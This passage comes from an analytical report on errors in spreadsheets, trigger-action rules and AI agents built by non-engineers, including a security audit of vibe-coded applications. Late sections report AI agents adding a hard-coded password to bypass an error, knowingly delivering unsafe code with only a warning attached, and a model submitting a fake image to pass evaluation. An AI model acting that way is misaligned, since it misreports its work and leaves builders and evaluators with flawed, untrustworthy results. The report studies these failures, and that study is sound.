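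These rates count errors, and the harm is harder to measure. Some scientists argue that a few corrupted names rarely change a paper's conclusions. Koh and colleagues point out that programs that look for patterns among genes leave out any gene whose name has been turned into a date, and that several of these genes are involved in cell division. The original names can't always be recovered. "Mar-01" can stand for either of two genes, and in 166 of the 987 affected files in the 2016 study, nothing else in the file identified the gene.

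### A warning about hidden data

The UK Information Commissioner enforces the law on data protection and freedom of information. In November 2023, after the Northern Ireland police published a spreadsheet naming all their staff, the Commissioner's office warned public authorities to stop answering information requests with original spreadsheets.

Thorne and Collins describe three breaches that followed. South Gloucestershire Council published responses to a planning application in a file whose hidden worksheets held personal details of 625 people. Royal Cornwall Hospitals released an editable spreadsheet that still contained three years of staff sickness records. Barking and Dagenham, a London council, disclosed about 6,500 lines of data on people in homeless accommodation.

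Thorne and Collins conclude that guidance alone is not enough. The breaches show that authorities still released spreadsheets with hidden data after the warning, but not whether this became rarer, because there is no count of how many spreadsheets they released before and after it, or how many of those held hidden data. People may also report more of these breaches now that they know to look for them. The South Gloucestershire file was part of a planning consultation, so whoever published it may not have thought a warning about information requests was relevant.

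A more dependable control is to export the data to a simple format before releasing it, as the Commissioner's office recommended. Thorne and Collins argue that a PDF or a CSV file (plain text, with no formulas or extra sheets) would have prevented several of the breaches. Either format leaves out hidden worksheets and the source data that Excel keeps behind a summary table. A CSV file still includes hidden rows, which caused the Afghan leak, but they would be visible to anyone who opened the file before sending it.

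### The default setting in Power Apps

In 2021, Microsoft's low-code platform, Power Apps, let a department build a public website, called a portal, on top of its own data. A health department, for example, could show everyone a list of vaccination sites while keeping its list of people with appointments private. Builders could also turn on a data feed that let other programs read a list. Anyone on the internet could then read that list too, unless the builder had also turned on a separate setting that enforced permissions. That setting was off by default, and Microsoft had documented this.

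The security company UpGuard found over a thousand openly readable lists on a few hundred portals (*By Design*, 2021). Many were harmless, but UpGuard notified 47 organisations about lists with personal information, which held 38 million records in total. Some contained Covid-19 contact-tracing data or job applicants' social security numbers. The organisations included American Airlines, Ford, the state of Indiana and Microsoft, which had exposed 332,000 records from its own payroll support site. Several government bodies told UpGuard that they had reviewed the security of their apps without spotting the problem.

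UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft in June 2021. Microsoft closed the case five days later because the behaviour was "by design". A Microsoft representative later said that only a small subset of customers had set up their portals this way, according to Jercich in *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records*. By then UpGuard had spent weeks contacting the affected organisations itself. Microsoft eventually released a tool for checking portals and turned permissions on by default for new portals.

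The owners of the 38 million records secured them after UpGuard got in touch, in some cases within days. The new default protected only portals built after it was introduced. Microsoft later required permissions for the data feeds on all sites, old and new, so a builder could no longer expose a list by forgetting one setting.

Builders kept exposing data in other ways. In November 2024, researcher Aaron Costello found 1.1 million records of National Health Service employees on misconfigured sites built with Power Pages, the newer name for the portals, as TechRepublic's *1.1 Million UK NHS Employee Records Exposed From Microsoft Power Pages Misconfiguration* reports. According to CyberScoop, one common mistake is to give "Anonymous Users", meaning any visitor, access to all the data. In Echo Live's *Irish researcher finds 1.1 million NHS employee records were leaked*, Costello praised Microsoft's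 warning banners but thought that builders didn't understand the consequences of ignoring them.

Criminals have since started looking for the same mistake. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, issued a *Cybersecurity Alert* to its members about a group, first identified in mid-2026, that copies data from misconfigured sites and demands a ransom. The alert mentions more than 10,000 potentially vulnerable sites but doesn't estimate how many expose private data.

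None of these reports compares the share of exposed portals before and after the default changed, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The change probably helped, because in 2021 a builder could expose a list by overlooking a setting, whereas afterwards someone had to grant access to strangers. Fewer people should make that mistake, although the NHS case shows that its effects can be just as serious.

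### Rules for companies, banks and government

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. Section 404 requires senior executives to assess whether the company's controls over financial reporting work, and an outside auditor then examines that assessment. If the executives find one material weakness, meaning more than a remote chance that a serious misstatement will go undetected, they can't call the controls effective. A company that uses spreadsheets to prepare its accounts therefore has to control the spreadsheets.

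Companies had little guidance on how to do this. The control framework most of them adopted contained two short paragraphs on end-user computing and didn't mention spreadsheets. In 2004, the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers published a six-page report that recommended listing every spreadsheet used in financial reporting, ranking them by risk, and then choosing controls. The controls included formal approval of changes, restricted access, reconciliation of inputs, and a check of the logic by someone other than the builder.

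In *Sarbanes-Oxley*, Panko and Ordway thought the report's advice was valuable but had the wrong priorities. Its nine risk factors began with spreadsheet complexity and mentioned testing only in the last. Panko and Ordway argued that a spreadsheet's length predicts the number of errors better than its complexity does, and that a lack of testing is a devastating weakness in itself.

In May 2005, Panko polled about 800 finance professionals and company officers during a webcast. 88% said their firm used spreadsheets of material importance in its financial reporting, but only 16% said their firm tested nearly all of them. The 16% figure is probably too high, because Panko and Ordway found that most people who claimed to test a spreadsheet had only looked it over. Panko and Ordway expected most companies and auditors to make vague statements about spreadsheet controls or ignore the subject.

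The poll is a useful baseline because many companies were still preparing for their first assessment. But it measured testing rather than errors, and the later audits by Powell and colleagues don't separate companies covered by the Act from the rest. This evidence therefore can't show whether the Act made spreadsheets more accurate. Section 404 assessments cover whether a company's controls are effective, and a company can document many controls without counting the remaining errors.

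Bank supervisors have more leverage because they can make poor controls expensive. According to Panko and Ordway, the international Basel II accord required banks without solid reporting systems or risk controls to set aside more capital, which limited their lending and therefore their profits. In 2011, US supervisors told banks to keep an inventory of their models and have people other than the developers validate them. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority introduced similar expectations in May 2024.

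JPMorgan approved the faulty risk model behind the London Whale losses within a year of the US guidance. This single failure can't prove that the guidance did no good. Judging its effect would require error rates for banks' models from before and after 2011, which banks don't normally publish.

The British government tightened its own rules after an expensive failure. In 2012, the Department for Transport abandoned a £9 billion competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line because of errors in the model it had used to compare bids. The model mishandled inflation, passenger numbers and the guarantees bidders had to provide. Thorne and Collins put the refunds to the four bidders at about £40 million, and cite a report that the total cost to taxpayers could reach £300 million.

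A 2013 Treasury review recommended quality assurance and a single named senior owner for every model critical to a department's business. In 2022, the National Audit Office found progress, but also significant weaknesses in how departments produced and used models. This finding is about working practices, so it doesn't establish whether the models contain fewer errors.

### The firm with no errors

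Powell and colleagues found no errors in the five spreadsheets that one small consulting firm supplied for their follow-up audit. They called the spreadsheets "works of art" and credited the firm's highly educated staff and its culture of demanding excellence.

Croll (2008), in *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence*, proposed a different explanation. Croll argued that the only known way to remove spreadsheet errors systematically is for several people to inspect every cell repeatedly, so the firm must have used that method or some other serious engineering process. Croll inferred this from the result and had no account of how the firm worked. The same reasoning would apply to four of the other 20 spreadsheets in the audit, which also had no errors, but Croll didn't suggest that their builders had inspected every cell.

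Luck is an unlikely explanation, although Croll's estimate of its odds, about 0.03%, is too low. That calculation treats the firm as if Croll had picked it before seeing the results. If the nine clean spreadsheets among the audit's 25 had been distributed at random across the five organisations, the chance of at least one organisation having five clean spreadsheets would have been about 1.2%.

The firm may also have chosen its five best spreadsheets, since consultants who sell analysis may have been especially careful about what they showed outsiders. The auditors raised only five issues about the firm's spreadsheets, compared with 376 about the other 20, so the firm is less likely to have talked them out of their findings.

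The two explanations may not differ much. Educated people make many errors in experiments, so a culture of excellence probably reduces errors through some kind of checking. Powell and colleagues could have settled much of the dispute by asking the firm who reviewed each spreadsheet and for how long.

Croll also proposed a test that any organisation could use. An auditor picks five important spreadsheets at random and examines them thoroughly. If none contains an error that changes a result, the organisation probably has its spreadsheets under control. In the other four organisations, 45% of the spreadsheets had no such error, so an organisation like them would pass less than 2% of the time (0.45^5).

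Random selection keeps people from submitting only their best work, and the test measures results instead of paperwork. But the test is so strict that an organisation where 80% of spreadsheets meet the standard would still fail about two times in three. An auditor can learn little from a fail without also checking how many of the five spreadsheets were faulty and how badly.

### Inventories, owners and replacements

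Thorne and Collins consider identifying critical spreadsheets the most important first step an organisation can take. A company needs an inventory because it can't review its most important tools without knowing which ones they are. But an inventory doesn't correct errors by itself, and Thorne and Collins don't compare organisations with and without one. An inventory also depends on who fills it in. Under APEX's rule, for example, users decided which systems were critical.

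A named owner is supposed to keep a tool working as staff and circumstances change. At the 2026 Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race, the organisers positioned the starting barrier using a spreadsheet whose figure had to be corrected to give the full 2,400 metres. The experienced staff who knew this had left, nobody made the correction, and the horses ran about 37 metres short. An owner might have written the correction into the spreadsheet or told a successor about it. But the staff who knew about the fault were effectively the spreadsheet's owners, and they worked around it for years without fixing it. Naming an owner helps only if the job includes maintenance and a proper handover.

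Reconciliation has better support because in several cases it found a mistake or would obviously have found it. It can fail when the person being checked supplies both sets of figures. Allfirst calculated a risk ratio for each trader, and its back office was meant to gather the data independently. John Rusnak, a trader who was hiding his losses, persuaded the staff to use data from his own computer, which he had altered to make the ratio look acceptable.

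Comparing records can also expose fraud that is hard to spot in any single file. In 1999, workers at the Sellafield nuclear plant in England faked safety checks on fuel pellets by copying completed inspection spreadsheets and changing the batch numbers. An inspector uncovered the fraud after noticing that the data for successive batches were suspiciously similar.

Some organisations replace a spreadsheet when it becomes too important to remain one. The Williams Formula One team ran its car-building process from an Excel workbook with 20,000 cells until 2025, when it switched to purpose-built systems. Thorne and Collins praise Williams for doing this before the workbook caused a public disaster, although its limits had already contributed to operational problems. They give no figures for errors or delays before and after the change.

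A professionally built system should remove some risks, such as hidden worksheets and formulas that anyone can overwrite, and its developers will probably test it more thoroughly. It can still leave out a car part that nobody remembered to specify. It is also slower to change, and people often build their own tools because they can't wait for the IT department, as happened at APEX. If an organisation replaces a critical spreadsheet without dealing with these delays, somebody may soon build another one.

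## Which findings about spreadsheets should hold for agents, and which should not?

Agents have no cells, so the error rates from spreadsheet studies don't apply to them. Findings about people are more likely to carry over. A clerk who forgets that suppliers sometimes deliver half an order will forget it whether they are writing a formula or an instruction. Findings that depend on how a spreadsheet works, such as the value of reading every formula, may not hold for agents.

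### Where the tools differ

Trigger-action rules, which carry out a fixed action whenever a chosen event happens, fall between a spreadsheet and an agent. People without programming skills build these rules, which then run automatically.

| | Spreadsheet | Trigger-action rule | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the logic | The builder, one formula at a time | The builder, by picking an event and an action from menus | The builder writes instructions; the model works out the steps and fills the gaps |
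| Same input, same result? | Yes | Yes, unless a connected service fails | Not always |
| Output | Usually a figure that a person then uses | An action | An action, often several in a row |
| Can someone undo it? | Usually, until somebody relies on the figure | Depends on the action | Depends on the action |
| What the builder can inspect | Every formula | Every rule, but not easily how rules combine | The instructions and any log of past steps |
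| What can change it without the builder | Very little | A change to a connected service | A change to a connected service or to the model |

When the model works out the steps, the clerk can no longer click on the wrong cell, but the agent may follow rules the clerk never wrote, like the one that closed an order after a part-delivery.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested how well models fill such gaps. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each prompt stated half of a task's requirements. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, but only 22.9% for those that apply only in some situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather or, in our case, handling part-deliveries. The models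 tested are now old, and the more capable ones guessed better, so current models probably do better. But stating every requirement didn't solve the problem, because the models followed each one less reliably as the list grew.

A spreadsheet that passes a thorough check stays correct until somebody edits it or gives it a new kind of input. An agent may fail at a task it has already done correctly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) got different outcomes from repeated runs of the same task, even with the models' adjustable randomness set to zero where possible. One successful test is therefore weaker evidence that an agent works than that a formula does.

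Managers weigh the output of many spreadsheets against other evidence, but no manager does this for the invoice agent. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, yet unacceptable when it works unattended. Some of the invoice agent's actions are also harder to undo than others, since the clerk can reverse a ledger entry but can't unsend an email to a supplier.

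Inspection is the best-supported control for spreadsheets, but it probably transfers worst to agents. A colleague can read the clerk's instructions in a few minutes, but the instructions don't determine what the model will do with an odd invoice. The 60% detection rate for people reading spreadsheets therefore has no obvious equivalent for agents. One advantage of agents is that, if the platform keeps a log, a reviewer can see what the agent did with each invoice, which is often more informative than reading the instructions.

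Model updates have no close parallel in spreadsheets. When Yang and colleagues kept their prompts the same and switched to a newer version of the model, most results held steady or improved. But performance on 5.9% of the unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, nearly twice the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. If an office worker's agent relies on the model correctly guessing a requirement the worker never stated, an update could suddenly stop it from meeting that requirement. Mashups, small web tools that people assembled from other companies' services, had a similar problem. Kuttal (2019) describes how changes in those services could make mashups behave unexpectedly, while the hidden code made the cause hard to find.

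### If this happens, do that

IFTTT, short for "if this then that", is the best-known service for trigger-action rules. By October 2016 it could connect 364 kinds of devices and online services. One user's rule posted a message on Twitter whenever a fitness tracker logged 10,000 steps.

*Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, 2017) analysed 19,323 IFTTT rules, then called "recipes", that users had published for others to copy. The researchers labelled each trigger and action by who could find out about it and who could cause it. They counted a recipe as potentially unsafe if it could pass private information to a wider audience, or if it let a less trusted source control something more trusted. About half were potentially unsafe. According to the study's slides, *Security & Privacy Flaws in End-User IoT Programming*, 17% of recipes had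 only the first problem, 23% had only the second and 10% had both.

One recipe saved every email attachment to a cloud folder. If the folder synchronised with the user's other devices, a malicious attachment would reach all of them. The invoice agent has a similar weakness, because anyone who knows the address of the accounts mailbox can send the agent something to process.

The figure of one half is a poor measure of actual harm. The researchers couldn't see anyone's settings, so they had to assume, for example, that a cloud folder was shared. Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020), in *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, therefore collected the 732 rules that 28 people had installed and asked those people how they used them. An updated version of the analysis flagged 57% of the rules. After looking at the context, Cobb and colleagues judged that just over 3% of all the rules could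 realistically leak something harmful and that 8.6% posed a serious risk of outside control, so at most about 12% had either problem. Everyone with rules that used cloud files said that the files weren't shared. Of the rules flagged for outside control, 64% only added to a log or sent the user a notification.

The 28 participants were home-automation enthusiasts, 27 of them men, so the 12% figure doesn't apply to offices. An accounts agent handles other people's data and does more than send notifications, so a larger share of its theoretical weaknesses may be real. Still, the gap between 57% and 12% is a good reason to be cautious about any survey that treats the number of agents with risky access as a measure of harm.

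Surbatovich and colleagues also found that rules could set each other off without their owner realising. People with 30 recipes had, on average, at least two that formed a chain, in which one recipe's action triggered another. Two agents that share a mailbox could trigger each other in the same way. If the invoice agent copies its supplier queries to a colleague whose own agent answers incoming mail, that agent could reply to them, which neither builder planned for.

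People also struggle to see what is wrong with a faulty rule. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) describes an online study in which 153 participants predicted what rules would do. Half of the rules contained one of ten kinds of fault, and most kinds made correct predictions harder.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, asked people to repair rules in a simulated smart home. Ten participants worked without special tools. No more than two of them fully fixed the fault in four of the five tasks, and five did in the easiest task. In 21 of their 50 attempts, the participant misunderstood what the parts of a rule meant, and all 21 failed. For instance, some people thought that "if brightness goes below level 3" applied for as long as the room was dark, but the rule fired only at the moment the brightness dropped. This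 problem has persisted through a decade of research. Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025), in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, still report that non-programmers often confuse events.

Plain-language instructions should prevent much of this confusion, because the model can usually infer what the builder meant. They won't help when the builder leaves out a condition. Palekar (2019) distinguishes faults that software can detect by logic alone from those that depend on the user's intention. For example, someone who wants a rule to run when a light turns on after 6pm, but forgets to include the time, has written a valid rule that runs whenever the light turns on.

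### Build errors and run errors

A build error is a fault in an agent's instructions, connections or permissions. It stays until someone fixes it and can affect every case it applies to. A run error happens when the instructions cover a case but the model gets it wrong on that occasion, perhaps by misreading a figure that it normally reads correctly. Spreadsheets have plenty of build errors. The closest they have to run errors are the typing mistakes people make when they enter new data.

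Suppose the invoice agent has 30 instructions, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the compounding formula for spreadsheets gives a 45% chance of at least one lasting fault. If the agent also makes a run error on 0.5% of the 400 invoices it handles each month, it takes two wrong actions a month on average.

Both rates are assumptions. Thorne and Collins put the usual error rate for spreadsheet cells at roughly 1% to 5%, so 2% is plausible, but the rate for instructions may differ. The chance of a lasting fault would be 26% at an error rate of 1% per instruction and 71% at 4%.

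The two kinds of error also differ in how much damage they do and how a test might reveal them. If the lasting fault concerns part-deliveries, and these make up 5% of invoices, the agent mishandles 20 invoices every month, ten times as many as it gets wrong through run errors. If the clerk tests the agent on 20 randomly chosen invoices before switching it on, there is a 36% chance that none is a part-delivery and the fault goes unseen. Including a part-delivery on purpose would probably reveal the fault at once, but the clerk has forgotten that such invoices exist. The same 20 invoices have only about a 10% chance of revealing a run error, and choosing them more carefully would not change that much, so someone has to keep checking the agent's work after it starts.

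Build errors and run errors aren't always easy to tell apart. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines three possible reasons why an agent succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next: randomness, ambiguous instructions and differences in the plan it follows. An ambiguous instruction is a build error that can look like a run error. With no rule for part-deliveries, the model might correctly leave the order open 80% of the time and close it the other 20%. A clerk who tested one part-delivery would have an 80% chance of seeing the right result, and one who tested five would still have a 33% chance of seeing no failures. A clerk who did see a failure might dismiss it as a random lapse instead of adding the missing rule.

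### The case against the comparison

Spreadsheet mistakes have hardly changed in thirty years, but language models improve within months. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, data analysis and video. Its score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a professional's (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best score was 2.5% in October 2025 (Mazeika et al., 2025, *Remote Labor Index*) and 16% eight months later (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). The current figure is 41.3% (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*).

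At that pace, any measured error rate for agents may be out of date by publication. The 0.5% run error rate in the invoice example could easily be ten times too high within a year or two. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, note that the projects in such tests are well defined and self-contained. A freelance client supplies a brief and the necessary files, while the invoice agent gets only what the clerk thought to write down. A higher score on the index is therefore stronger evidence of fewer run errors than of fewer build errors.

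Unlike spreadsheets, models can also ask questions. A model helping to build the agent could ask the clerk what should happen when a supplier delivers only part of an order. Part-deliveries, credit notes and duplicate invoices are common enough that a capable model should ask about them. This could reduce omissions, the errors that human reviewers find hardest to detect, and it is the best reason to doubt that the spreadsheet findings will hold for agents. Thorne (2024), in *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in Generative AI and Large Language Models*, expected that planning a prompt in advance, even with a simple mind map, would prevent some omissions, but found little research on whether it does. A model's questions would provide some of that planning for people who wouldn't otherwise do it.

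The benefit depends on the model asking questions during the build and on the clerk thinking about them. It is also limited to what the model has reason to ask about. If only the clerk knows that one supplier's "final" invoices are never final, the subject may not come up.

Models can test their work too. In the mid-2026 round of the Remote Labor Index, each agent worked with a second one that opened the finished files, compared them with the brief and sent back anything that fell short. The Center for AI Safety credited this arrangement with turning extra spending into better work, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. But the report also says that when the Center tried AI judges in place of human ones, they overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of almost three and Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of about two and a half. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted a fake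 image of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model itself.

A test also needs a standard that is independent of the thing it tests. A model that checks the invoice agent against the clerk's instructions can confirm that the agent follows them but may not detect that one is missing. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests how much software can help when a person supplies the standard. They built a tool that let users mark what the smart home should or shouldn't have done and then proposed repairs. Participants who misunderstood the rules fixed the fault in 14 of 23 attempts with the tool and in none of 21 without it. Some of those who failed with the tool rejected every correct repair because they misread what it would do.

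Better models may also lead people to check less. In *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024) call factual errors by AI "gaps we know how to plug" and worry more that people will accept any output that has no obvious fault. They argue this without measuring it. Checking less is sensible when there are fewer errors, but it becomes a problem if checking falls faster than errors do, or if the remaining errors are the serious ones.

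On balance, progress in AI weakens the comparison with spreadsheets most for slips and run errors, and less for what the builder forgets, how much access the builder grants and whether anyone looks at the results.

### Six predictions

These predictions apply to agents that office workers build for their own or their team's work. All of them are inferences from the older tools.

Agents should have fewer mechanical slips than spreadsheets, because their builders type few figures and don't select cells. Builders will still make some slips, such as entering an approval limit of £5,000 as £500 or picking the wrong mailbox from a list. An experiment could test this prediction by having one group build a spreadsheet and another build an agent for the same task. The prediction would be wrong if the agent builders made as many slips as the spreadsheet builders.

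Omissions should persist and so make up a larger share of the errors. People don't think of every special case, and models guess badly at rules that apply only sometimes. To test this, researchers could choose a job with ten special cases that experienced staff handle every week and ask those staff to build an agent, without giving them a list of the cases. They could then count how many cases the agent handles correctly. If the agent handled nearly all of them, models' guesses and questions would have largely solved the problem.

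Like people who build spreadsheets, people who build agents will probably be overconfident. They rarely learn about silent failures, and an agent's fluent messages look competent even when its work is wrong. This prediction could well be wrong, because most people have heard that AI makes things up, a warning they don't hear about Excel. Researchers could test it with Panko's method by asking builders to estimate the probability that their agent will fail at least one of a set of test cases. If the average estimate were close to the share of agents that fail at least one, builders wouldn't be overconfident.

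An agent's errors will probably be found late, and often by someone other than the builder. Nobody is watching an agent that works at night. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar problem with a second tool, which inferred faults from people's manual corrections. It was of limited help in the two tasks where the residents were asleep or away when the fault occurred, because nobody was there to correct anything. The prediction would be wrong if builders usually found wrong actions within a day or two. A fair test would have to sample the agents' logs rather than count reported incidents.

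Harm should depend more on an agent's permissions than on its size. A two-line agent that can pay suppliers can lose more money than a 200-line agent that drafts summaries. Thorne and Collins make a similar point about spreadsheets, and most of the harmless rules in Cobb and colleagues' study were harmless because they could do so little. A study would count against this prediction if it included agents that never caused trouble and found that the number of instructions predicted losses better than permissions did.

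Warning people who build agents should have only a weak effect. Publicity didn't reduce the rate of corrupted gene names, and Panko's warning to students helped only modestly. Cobb and colleagues' participants were generally unconcerned even after the researchers explained the possible harms, although most of them had little to worry about. This prediction would be wrong if a company warned a random half of its builders, changed nothing else, and found six months later that their agents had half as many serious faults as those of the unwarned builders.

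## How often do agents built by non-engineers go wrong?

In Clutch's September 2026 survey, 95% of employees reported problems with their AI agents. That figure includes anyone who has ever had a problem, however rarely, so it isn't an error rate. The other evidence from 2026 includes a security audit of applications that people made with AI and tests of the models that agents run on. None of it measures how often a representative sample of employee-built agents gets tasks wrong.

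To measure the error rate properly, researchers would start from a list of every agent running in a varied group of companies, since volunteers tend to submit their best work. They would pick agents at random, then pick random actions from each agent's log and ask someone who knows the job what the agent should have done. They would also need the incoming work, because a log doesn't list the invoice that an agent skipped. Checking 50 actions from each of 200 agents would take about 500 hours at three minutes per action, which is feasible. If 0.5% of the actions were wrong, the checkers would find about 50 errors, enough for a rough estimate, though it would be less precise if a few bad agents caused most of them. To learn whether engineers do better, the researchers would need a second sample of agents that engineers had built for similar jobs.

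### What workers report

The most common problem in Clutch's survey was inaccurate or misleading information, which 70% of employees reported, according to Tilo. Employees also said their agent had sent something it shouldn't have, such as an email (49%), wrongly deleted or modified something (42%), or got stuck repeating the same action (31%).

Tilo gives these as percentages of "employees" without specifying which ones. The base is probably either everyone who had built an agent or only the builders who reported a problem, rather than the whole sample, because only about 61% of the sample had built one. The choice between the two makes little difference, since 49% of the builders who reported a problem would be 47% of all builders.

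The 49% who had an agent wrongly send something are harder to explain, because only 20% used agents to draft email or manage an inbox. Agents can send messages as part of other work, but some respondents may have counted any bad output as wrongly sent, such as a poor summary in a chat window. The 42% figure could be similarly inflated. Most respondents used agents to write, edit or summarise, and an agent that spoils a paragraph in a draft has "modified something", though this is much less serious than deleting a customer's record.

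Even if every respondent understood the questions in the same way, the answers would fit a huge range of error rates. Suppose every agent is equally likely to make a certain kind of mistake on any task. The compounding formula for spreadsheet cells then applies, with tasks in place of cells, and working backwards gives the error rate that would produce each of Clutch's figures:

| Tasks each agent has done | Error rate if 49% have had the problem | Error rate if 95% have had it |
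|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3% | 13.9% |
| 200 | 0.34% | 1.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.03% | 0.15% |

The survey results Tilo reports don't include how many tasks the agents had done, so the true error rate could be anywhere in the table or outside it. Real agents also differ in reliability, and if some fail constantly and others hardly ever, the average error rate has to be higher than in the table to produce the same share. The survey also misses mistakes nobody noticed.

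Clutch's respondents may not be typical either. In *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026), published in June by Section, a company that sells AI training, only 13% of workers reported building AI automations. Fewer than 10% could even roughly define an AI agent, so loose definitions may explain some of the gap between that 13% and Clutch's 61%. But the gap is nearly fivefold, which still suggests that Clutch surveyed unusually keen AI users. They might build better agents than their colleagues would, or they might run agents more often and so see more go wrong.

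The AI agencies that Clutch lists benefit if managers believe that home-made agents are popular and unreliable. Eight in ten of the users surveyed also said that agents gave them faster turnaround, and some reported fewer errors in their work.

Tech.co's *A Quarter of IT Leaders Say AI Mistakes Have Impacted Their Business* gives a much lower figure, 25%, for mistakes that affected the business, based on a survey that included 1,250 IT decision-makers. This figure and Clutch's 95% could both be accurate, since most AI mistakes may be too small to affect a business. IT leaders may also never hear about mistakes made by agents that employees in other departments built.

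### Flaws in applications that AI wrote

Vibe coding means making software by describing it to an AI model without reading the code the model writes. It lets people with little programming experience create whole applications, and researchers can inspect the resulting code. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 such applications for security flaws.

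Deng and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where people store and share code, for traces of two AI tools: Claude Code, a command-line coding agent, and Lovable, a platform that builds applications from plain-language requests. The search found 74,800 projects. They removed those that were tiny, huge or barely documented, then kept only projects that AI had started and in which it had written at least 90% of the code. That left 9,041 applications, 96% of them web applications. Of the web applications, 984 were live, and the researchers chose 200 of these at random.

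Two AI auditing programs examined each application, using two sets of security instructions, and produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. Many were duplicates or false alarms. The researchers kept a flaw only if two of them independently judged that an attacker could exploit it, which left 1,186 vulnerabilities.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability, and Deng and colleagues rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities critical or high in severity. The most common type, found in 64% of applications, was a missing or incomplete check on who may see or change something. A healthcare provider's platform exposed a large volume of customer information this way.

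The 91.0% has the same weakness as the claim that 94% of spreadsheets contain errors, because an application counts even if it has only one flaw. The severity ratings make it more worrying than the spreadsheet figure, although the researchers showed only that attackers could exploit the flaws, not that any had done so. Applications over 20,000 lines had an average of 12.4 vulnerabilities, compared with 2.1 in those of 5,000 lines or fewer. But the smaller applications had almost four times as many per line, so a small tool isn't necessarily safe.

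The study can't show whether engineers would have done better, because it has no comparison group of applications that people wrote themselves. It found access-control flaws in 64% of the vibe-coded applications, and it lists a figure of only 3.7% for applications in data from OWASP, an organisation that ranks web security risks. Deng and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly because the scope and detection methods differ so much. The study's four AI audits of each application, followed by human review, could simply have found more flaws.

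It is also unclear how many of the builders were non-engineers. Deng and colleagues selected projects by how much of the code AI had written, regardless of who prompted it, and many projects on GitHub belong to programmers. Vulnerabilities were about equally widespread in the Claude Code and Lovable projects. If Lovable attracts more people who can't code, this may mean that the builder's background mattered less than leaving the work to AI. The evidence for this is weak because the two tools differ in other ways.

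The 91.0% isn't an estimate for agents. A security flaw in an application does harm only if someone exploits it, whereas the invoice agent can wrongly close an order with no attacker involved. The audit also didn't cover ordinary mistakes such as wrong totals. The causes of the flaws are more relevant to agents than the percentage, because many of the flaws began with something the person or the model overlooked.

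| Type of defect | Share of vulnerabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: the user or the AI didn't recognise a security requirement | 63.4% | A user published database backups that the AI had assumed they would keep private |
| Objective: getting the application to work came before security | 23.1% | The AI added a login with a built-in password to get around an error |
| Memory: the AI lost track of a requirement during the project | 13.5% | The AI postponed the password check and never added it |

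One kind of knowledge defect caused 55.5% of the vulnerabilities. The application broke a rule that software must follow to be safe but that the user's request did not mention, such as checking data before using it. This resembles the clerk's failure to mention part-deliveries and fits the prediction that omissions will persist when AI does the building.

The 55.5% figure is less certain than it looks, because Deng and colleagues inferred each cause from the code, its history and its comments. They could identify an unsafe user instruction only if the project's files preserved it, and they found just nine. Some flaws they attributed to an unstated rule may have come from what the user asked for.

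### What changed the results

Deng and colleagues then tested whether a different request, model or set-up would have prevented some of the flaws. They chose 70 vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked a coding agent for the same feature again. The baseline was a short request from a non-expert to GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model. Seven other conditions each changed one thing. They made three attempts per vulnerability under each condition, for a total of 1,680 runs.

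| Condition | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has extra security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Baseline | 25.7% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

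Telling the agent that the code had to be ready for production, an instruction anyone can give, cut the rate by more than half. Asking for well-structured code or for a review made a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The most surprising result is that the flaw returned almost twice as often as at baseline when requests were detailed and contained the kind of technical instructions an engineer might write. After reading the records of the runs, Deng and colleagues concluded that the agent had followed these requests more literally and used less of its own judgement about security. An engineer would normally also read and test the code, so this doesn't mean that engineers build worse software. But an office worker who copies an engineer's style of request without being able to check the result may be worse off than one who asks in plain words.

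These percentages don't measure how often new projects go wrong, because the researchers chose tasks in which an AI had already made a mistake and looked only for the original flaw. The experiment does confirm that one successful attempt proves little, since in 22% of the combinations of flaw and condition, three identical attempts produced a mixture of safe and unsafe code.

In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned, the agent recognised the risk and delivered the unsafe code anyway, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain every failure. The agent often added a warning or a comment instead of fixing the flaw, which is of little use to a builder who doesn't read code.

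### How much depends on the model?

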